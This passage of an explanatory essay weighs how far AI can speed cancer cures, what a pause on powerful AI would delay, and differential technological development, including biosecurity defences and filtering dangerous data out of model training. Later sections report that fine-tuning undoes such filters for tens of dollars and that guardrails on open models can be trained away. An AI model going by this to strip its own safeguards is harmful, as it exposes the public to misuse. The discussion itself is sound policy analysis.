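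No drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market when Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* appeared in summer 2026. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, say a limited number of "AI-assisted" medicines have won approval. Both statements can be true because large-scale medical research uses machine learning almost everywhere, and nobody has agreed on how much of it makes a drug AI-discovered.

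Success rates give a broader picture than a few well-known drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues tracked molecules from companies built around AI up to 2023, and *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their percentages. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports newer figures for small drug companies.

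| Drugs | Passed phase I | Passed phase II |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered, up to 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| AI-enabled, small companies, latest three years | 75% | About the same as similar companies without AI |
| Drugs in general | 40–65% | 29–40%, depending on the source |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests an explanation. Passing phase I depends largely on the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing safe molecules that the body handles well. Passing phase II depends on whether the drug's target matters in the disease, which AI has not yet made easier to predict. An explanation less flattering to AI, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues, is that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

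The phase II figure is too uncertain to support either optimism or pessimism. Only ten drugs were counted, and four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* also points out that many of the results come from company announcements. A drug that finished phase II by 2023 was designed years earlier, with much weaker AI than companies have now.

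If the phase I advantage is real, it is useful because more drugs would reach phase III. For example, if AI raised the phase I success rate from 50 to 85 percent, and 40 percent of the drugs that passed still succeeded in phase II, 34 of every 100 drugs entering trials would reach phase III instead of 20. But each would take as long to get there as before. Roland reports that success rates across the industry had not changed, and that development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade, partly because trials were slow to enrol patients.

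### A century of progress in a decade

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought this could eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

Amodei's forecast starts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and running as millions of copies. He expects it to do nearly everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

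Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of biological progress by giving scientists new ways to measure or alter living things. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If such discoveries are rare mainly because few people are clever enough to make the connection, millions of clever machines could make them at ten times the present rate. Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others finish.

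CRISPR supports this argument only in part. Hindsight makes the connection look easier to make than it was, and a list of successful discoveries leaves out the clever ideas that failed in the laboratory. Still, 25 years is a long time for a useful idea to go unused, and there are plausibly others like it.

Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that it was likely if AI kept improving at its usual pace for another year or two. By his reckoning, the five to ten years in his forecast have not begun, so the shortage of cures so far does not refute it. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the forecast should come true between 2033 and 2038. Still, Transformer quotes him as saying that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

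He has also put more emphasis on regulation. In 2024 he argued that much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, and that very effective ones could get through in about a year. In 2026 he wrote that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and that, without reform, a surge in new candidates would overwhelm the system. His timetable therefore depends on governments as well as on AI. He wants regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and data from earlier patients in place of some control groups.

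### What else sets the pace

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, thinks AI companies have misunderstood what holds back cures for cancer. She argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly designed incentives are bigger obstacles than a lack of intelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*. *AI vs Cancer*, the audio version of her essay on the subject, describes where AI speeds up cancer research and where the promises fall short. Javorsky works for the institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, while Amodei's company sells AI, so both have an interest in the answer.

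The best evidence for her view is AlphaFold, the success that optimists cite most. This Google DeepMind program predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and in 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. Laboratory scientists had needed about 50 years to work out half of them. As Transformer explains, AlphaFold could learn from a huge public collection of shapes that scientists had already measured, and scientists could check its predictions. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and no comparable collection exists for it. Even the measurements are difficult to take. For example, recording what is inside a tumour cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cell become resistant to a drug.

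Patients also take time to respond to treatment. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the scientist Ruxandra Teslo criticises Amodei's suggestion that better drugs will bring trials down to a year. A trial that has to measure whether patients are still free of cancer after five years can't end any sooner, even if the drug is more likely to work.

Amodei and Teslo are each right about some diseases. A trial needs roughly a quarter as many patients if the drug's effect is twice as large, which makes enrolment much faster. A cure for a disease that kills within months would also show its effect within months. But a drug that prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds might need a decade of observation however well it worked. Researchers could avoid that wait by finding an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts who will fall ill. Amodei and Teslo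 both want more such measures, and AI could help to find them. It would have to learn from data on patients whom doctors had followed for years, though, so the first ones will probably arrive slowly.

An approved treatment still has to reach patients. Amodei says medicine has an unusually good record of getting new treatments to people once they exist. That is true of many pills and vaccines, but much less true of costly gene therapies, or even of cheap vitamin A supplements, which many children still don't get. A cure that requires altering each patient's own cells would also need specialised factories and staff, which take years to build and train.

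Bostrom expects clinical trials to delay large falls in mortality. The delay hardly changes the best launch date in his model, because if trials take eight years whenever they begin, launching a year later still brings the cures a year later. But it means that many people who are old or ill today would die before the treatments arrived, even if the launch were immediate and successful.

### Which treatments need more powerful AI

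Most of these medical results came from narrow systems. The program in the Swedish trial reads mammograms, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Insilico Medicine used specialised software to choose rentosertib's target and generate its molecule. A pause on training general models more powerful than today's best would leave all of these in use, and researchers could keep improving them. The much broader ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want could easily hold back medical software as well, unless it made exceptions.

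Javorsky's plan for curing cancer could also go ahead during a pause, because it doesn't require a superintelligence. According to AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she wants to expand the AI tools that are already helping, invest in promising areas of biology and remove institutional obstacles.

Narrow AI systems may not be enough for the diseases that kill the most people. They do best where a problem is well defined and the data already exist. Sickle cell disease comes close, because it has a single molecular cause. But cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's involve many kinds of cell and change over decades. The hard part is often working out what is going wrong, which is also why ordinary drugs tend to fail in phase II. Amodei calls AlphaFold a narrow tool in a narrow domain, and his forecast assumes a general system that could form its own theories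 and design experiments to test them.

Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity research company, told Transformer that science will be limited less by cleverness than by the ability to gather useful observations. If he is right, a more general AI would soon run short of data, and a pause would delay few cures. But if such an AI could work out which data to collect, as Amodei believes, the delay could do great harm. Nobody has yet had a system like the one Amodei describes, so the results so far cannot settle this. Today's general models, which can already analyse data, write software and suggest experiments, would remain available during a pause.

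### What a two-year pause might delay

In a hypothetical case, a cure would save one million lives a year, compared with the nearly ten million that cancer kills. With steady progress in AI, researchers would discover the cure in year 3, and development and trials would take another ten years. A two-year pause delays only the discovery. In some rows, the trials also need a blood test that shows early whether the treatment is working, which other scientists are developing without AI.

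| Circumstances | Trials begin without the pause | Trials begin with the pause | Cure arrives | Deaths due to the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials can begin as soon as the cure is discovered | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 15 instead of 13 | 2 million |
| The blood test will be ready in year 4 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 15 instead of 14 | 1 million |
| The blood test will be ready in year 6 | Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 16 either way | None |
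| Existing AI is good enough to find the cure | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 13 either way | None |

In the first row, discovery takes only three of the 13 years, yet delaying it by two years leads to two million deaths. When each stage has to wait for the one before, a delay to any stage delays the cure by the same amount. Supporters of a pause therefore have to show that something else, like the blood test in the third row, would have held up the cure anyway, and not just that trials take much longer than discovery.

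A shortage of trial capacity could have the same effect. If AI produces more candidate treatments than the trial system can handle, as Amodei fears, a pause would partly shorten the queue rather than delay the cures in it. It would still delay a cure so promising that regulators would have moved it to the front.

Speeding up discovery has a limited benefit for the same reason. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer drug trials. If AI cut the discovery stage from three years to one and a half, a drug would arrive after about 12 years instead of 14. That would be a real gain for patients, but a century of progress in a decade would require much faster trials or far better drugs.

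The estimate of two million deaths in the first row could be too high, because other treatments may make the disease less deadly over the next 13 years. But a pause could also cause more deaths than that, because it might delay AI tools that would have shortened the trials, and it would probably delay more than one cure.

Some people who stand to benefit would accept a delay, though patients who are already dying may well disagree. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" so that society can approach powerful AI more carefully, even if it means losing her fertility.

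## Differential technological development: changing the order instead of the speed

Pausing a whole field holds back its cures along with its dangers. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. If it works, society avoids much of the risk and keeps most of the benefits.

### Bostrom's proposal

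Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), after explaining why bans often fail. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, especially one that needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is good enough, because a little cheating does little harm. But one person who evaded a ban on nanobots that replicate in the wild could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom concluded that governments should focus on what they can influence, which is how fast each technology develops and perhaps which arrives first.

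In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many countries had the means to attack, because a technology is very hard to contain once many people share it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless science effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. The forum article *Differential technological development* points out that the order of inventions can matter even if this is true. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of vaccines. People could have invented them before beginning long sea voyages, and that might have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought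 to the Americas.

The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. Sandberg describes a ban that has mostly worked. In 1995, before any army had used lasers designed to blind people in battle, governments agreed to prohibit them. Interest in such weapons has been low since, although armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors.

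### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed Bostrom's idea into a general approach to innovation policy. Their summary, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, divides the relevant technologies into four categories:

| Category | What it does | Example in biotechnology | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
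| Risk-increasing | Does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Methods of making a virus more contagious | Systems that can break into computers on their own |
| Safety | Changes a risky technology to make it less dangerous | An altered genetic code, so that an engineered microbe's genes would not work in wild species | Training methods that give AI systems safe goals |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without changing the risky technology | Vaccines against a whole family of viruses | Programs that find and repair security flaws |
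| Substitute | Offers similar benefits with less risk | Vaccines for wild animals that do not spread by themselves, in place of ones that do | A narrow program for predicting protein shapes, in place of a general system that can also do much else |

The best precedent is clean energy, a substitute for fossil fuels. Governments and companies kept investing in solar power while it was still too expensive to compete. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels falls by about 20 percent each time the total number ever shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 percent. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that the approach can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely, as fossil fuels had. But climate change does its damage gradually, which left time for a late substitute, and an engineered plague might not leave that time.

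Sandbrink and colleagues present the approach as a way to generate options, which governments should then weigh against other considerations. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but keeps the same categories.

### How the order affects the risk

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and a complete defence against it in year 15. In each unprotected year there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk over a gap of *g* years is:

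**total risk = 1 − 0.99ᵍ**

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Speed up the defence by three years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Slow the danger by three years | Year 13 | Year 15 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Slow both by three years | Year 13 | Year 18 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Speed up both by three years | Year 7 | Year 12 | 5 | 4.9% |

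Slowing both technologies equally leaves the total risk unchanged and postpones any benefits. Pausing a whole field has the same effect if the defence has to come from that field. Speeding everything up brings any benefits sooner but doesn't make anyone safer from this danger.

The table assumes that the defence works perfectly. If it only halves the yearly risk, shortening the gap from five years to two lowers the total risk in the 50 years after the danger arrives from 24 percent to just 23 percent. A defence that removes 90 percent of the yearly risk lowers the total to 9 percent, even with a five-year gap. It can therefore be better to wait for a more effective defence than to deploy a weak one sooner.

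### Kurzweil's programme of defences

Kurzweil wrote in 2004 that society's highest priority this century should be to keep defensive technologies "one or more steps ahead of destructive misuse". His programme includes heavy investment in defences, faster approval of new treatments, the Foresight Institute's guideline on self-replicating machines and Merkle's secure server. He expected each layer of protection to stop only threats up to a certain level of sophistication, so researchers would have to keep adding better ones.

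Bostrom also doubted that bans could be fully effective, wanted defences to come first, and suggested design rules similar to the Foresight guideline. Engineers could make nanobots depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He thought such precautions could make accidents extremely unlikely, so he worried more about deliberate misuse.

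Kurzweil and Bostrom disagreed about whether defences would keep up with the dangers. Kurzweil expected that they would, as long as researchers were free to work on them. Bostrom thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide shield against it. He also cited an experiment in which Australian researchers accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed half of even the vaccinated mice. If attacking is easier than defending, more money for defence may not close the gap, and somebody has to slow the attackers down.

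Bostrom was therefore willing to go much further than Kurzweil. If a laboratory built a general-purpose assembler before reliable defences existed, he wanted governments to limit its use temporarily, monitor compliance closely, put pressure on any country that refused to join and, as a last resort, use force. Kurzweil accepted bans on particular designs and some short moratoria but opposed broader controls. In a magazine article excerpted by the Foresight Institute, he warned that highly restrictive regulation and secret government programmes would create an unstable situation in which dangerous uses would probably prevail.

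Kurzweil's programme helps little if the defence takes longer to develop than the weapon. Bostrom's plan deals with that case, but it requires a coalition strong enough to police the world, which is close to what Kurzweil feared. The plan could also lead to a war over a danger that turned out to be imaginary.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted to favour inventions that make it easier to defend than to attack. He also wanted defences that ordinary people could use without handing more power to a central authority.

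That second preference sets him apart from Bostrom, whose 2002 list of protective technologies includes surveillance. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, because governments can use it for tyranny. An air filter or a well-secured computer protects its owner without giving anyone else control over them.

Buterin would combine acceleration with restrictions on AI. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed making people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If liability was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Chips would need regular permission from international bodies to keep running. Such a cut would slow AI far more than anything in Kurzweil's programme.

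In biosecurity, the Centre for Future Generations' *reinforcing biosecurity* recommends three layers of protection that would work against both natural and engineered germs. Laboratories would continuously sequence all the genetic material in samples to spot new germs early. Companies would aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of detecting a new pandemic. Meanwhile, technologies such as far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air of occupied rooms, would slow the spread.

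The layers depend on each other. If infections double every week, they increase about 20,000-fold in 100 days, so even a vaccine developed that quickly would come too late for many people. If cleaner air lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, infections would increase only about 140-fold over the same period. The layers also don't require anyone to predict which germ will come next.

Funding for this work has grown slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts US biodefence spending at about $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026, an increase of 59 percent before adjusting for inflation, even though Covid-19 came in between. It adds that work on the worst pandemics is especially neglected.

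In AI, the clearest progress has been in computer security. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Such tools favour defence only if software owners install the repairs before an attacker finds the same flaws, and many old systems rarely receive repairs.

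### Removing dangerous material from AI training

Developers can also filter a model's training data to slow a dangerous capability without slowing a whole field. This is fine-grained relinquishment. Its effects are unusually easy to measure because researchers can train the same model with and without the dangerous material.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed data related to cyberattacks but kept general programming skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing an open model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

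Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

As Moonshot intended, the cuts kept the new model below its rival, but they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Attackers can still download a far more capable tool than the company offered before.

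The cuts probably made the model only slightly less useful for ordinary work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring exactly how the cuts affected programming would require the uncut version's score on the same test. But defenders certainly lost something, because they also need to find flaws. Moonshot says that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

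Results from biology are similar. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested language models whose training data left out text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons without affecting their general abilities. It also remained effective through up to 10,000 steps of extra training, or "fine-tuning", intended to restore the missing knowledge.

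In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with and without viral proteins in the data. One test was to predict how mutations change a protein, which can help scientists anticipate how a virus will evolve but might also help somebody design a more dangerous one. Larger models did better. Without viral proteins in their training data, the models kept 99 percent of the improvement from larger size on non-viral proteins but only 36 percent on viral ones.

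The effect varied greatly between viruses, so the restriction may be less well targeted than it looks. In the largest model, filtering did the most damage to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and made almost no difference for the influenza family. The filter might therefore hinder research on HIV treatments while offering little protection against an engineered flu.

The protection is also cheap to remove. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest model's performance by fine-tuning it on the missing sequences, for at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. The cost rises with the size of the model, but even a hundredfold increase, to $8,000, would hardly stop a well-organised group. Filtering an open model may still stop people who lack the data or the skill to retrain it.

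Filtering an open protein model probably delays few treatments, because a laboratory working on HIV could restore the missing ability for $80. A competent attacker could do the same, so filtering doesn't delay them for long. Filtering is more useful in a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because outsiders can't retrain it freely.

### Uses that are hard to predict

Nielsen objects that people often can't tell which technologies are protective. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one may feel safer launching a first strike. Vaccines are usually defensive, yet an army that vaccinated its own soldiers could then release the disease. Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) might limit global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon, which a large share of the world's population depends on for food.

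Superintelligence is the most important disputed case. In 2002 Bostrom wanted it developed early, because it could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanobots. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people now count work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether people classify it according to whichever danger they are discussing most. But he also thinks it at least plausible that developing defences will eventually require superintelligence.

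Experts have badly misjudged much simpler inventions. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that prediction is easier in some cases than in others. Research that makes a virus more contagious is obviously dangerous, because the experiment is meant to increase contagiousness. When a technology improves gradually, as language models have, people can foresee some future misuse from present misuse. When a technology spreads slowly, people can study the harm and respond, as they did by adding seat belts to cars. General-purpose technologies are much harder to judge, which is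 a serious problem for applying the approach to advanced AI. Nielsen recommends regular independent assessments from varied sources.

### Knowledge that serves attack and defence

Even when a technology's effects are predicted correctly, it may help both sides. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026) makes this point about AI and terrorism. A model capable of doctoral-level reasoning in chemistry will also be able to reason about explosives, and the same ability makes it worth building. The article presents guardrails that limit what a model will do, and for whom, as a promising response. These work best when the developer controls access, since anyone with an open model's files can usually remove its guardrails through further training.

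Bostrom called an advance "neutral" for security if it helps attack and defence equally. He still thought such advances worth having, because they may protect people from natural disasters or have other benefits. Most medical biology probably belongs in this group, so his principle gives no reason to slow it.

When dangerous knowledge can't be separated from useful knowledge, it may still be possible to restrict who has access to it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep the complete version for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This loses fewer treatments than filtering, but someone has to decide whom to trust, and a thief could steal the complete version. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the more ambitious possibility of technologies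 that work only when used for defence.

Governments can also act at the point where someone uses dangerous knowledge to make a dangerous object. Many laboratories order DNA from companies, which can check each order for sequences from dangerous germs. Better screening would barely slow ordinary medical research. Sandberg warns that comparing orders with a list of known germs will not be enough, since a newly designed germ would not be on it. Laboratory benchtop machines that make DNA also let their owners avoid the companies.

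### Rivals who do not slow down

Despite Moonshot's restraint, attackers who want the best open tool can still use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the same test. Releasing the uncut Kimi, however, would have given them an even better one. Governments could make such restraint more widespread. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express.

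Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled when competing countries would deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A capable laggard may deploy the unsafe technology even while behind if the two are bitter enemies. A slowdown by the leader is also riskier than it looks if it lets the laggard catch up.

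Sandberg's best reply is that defences do not need everyone's agreement. Suppose 20 laboratories consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one goes ahead, a problem called the "unilateralist's curse". By the same arithmetic, if 20 funders each have only a 5 percent chance of seeing the value of a neglected vaccine, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pay for it.

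Rivals may welcome each other's defences. A vaccine that stops an epidemic in one country also protects its neighbours, and a fix for a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Missile shields are different because they can threaten the other side's ability to retaliate.

### When slowing still delays cures

Speeding up a defence doesn't delay the dangerous technology's benefits, though the money might have saved lives elsewhere. Slowing a dangerous technology that also has medical uses does delay its benefits. In the example with a 1 percent yearly risk, a three-year slowdown reduced the total risk by 2.9 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, that saves 2.9 million lives on average. If the technology would also have saved 500,000 patients a year, the slowdown leads to 1.5 million deaths and is still worthwhile. At two million patients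 a year, it leads to six million deaths and does more harm than good.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same slowdown saves well over 200 million lives on average, and almost no medical benefit could outweigh that. But if the yearly risk is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the average falls to about 2.5 million. Differential technological development still requires estimating small probabilities in some cases, but fewer decisions depend on those estimates, because a government can pay for vaccines, cleaner air and secure software without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

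Defences for advanced AI are harder to develop separately from the technology itself. Some safety research can use existing models or mathematics, and governments could fund more of it now. But if most of the work needs the most capable systems, as Bostrom's later model assumes, slowing their development also delays the defences, and the unprotected period stays as long as before.
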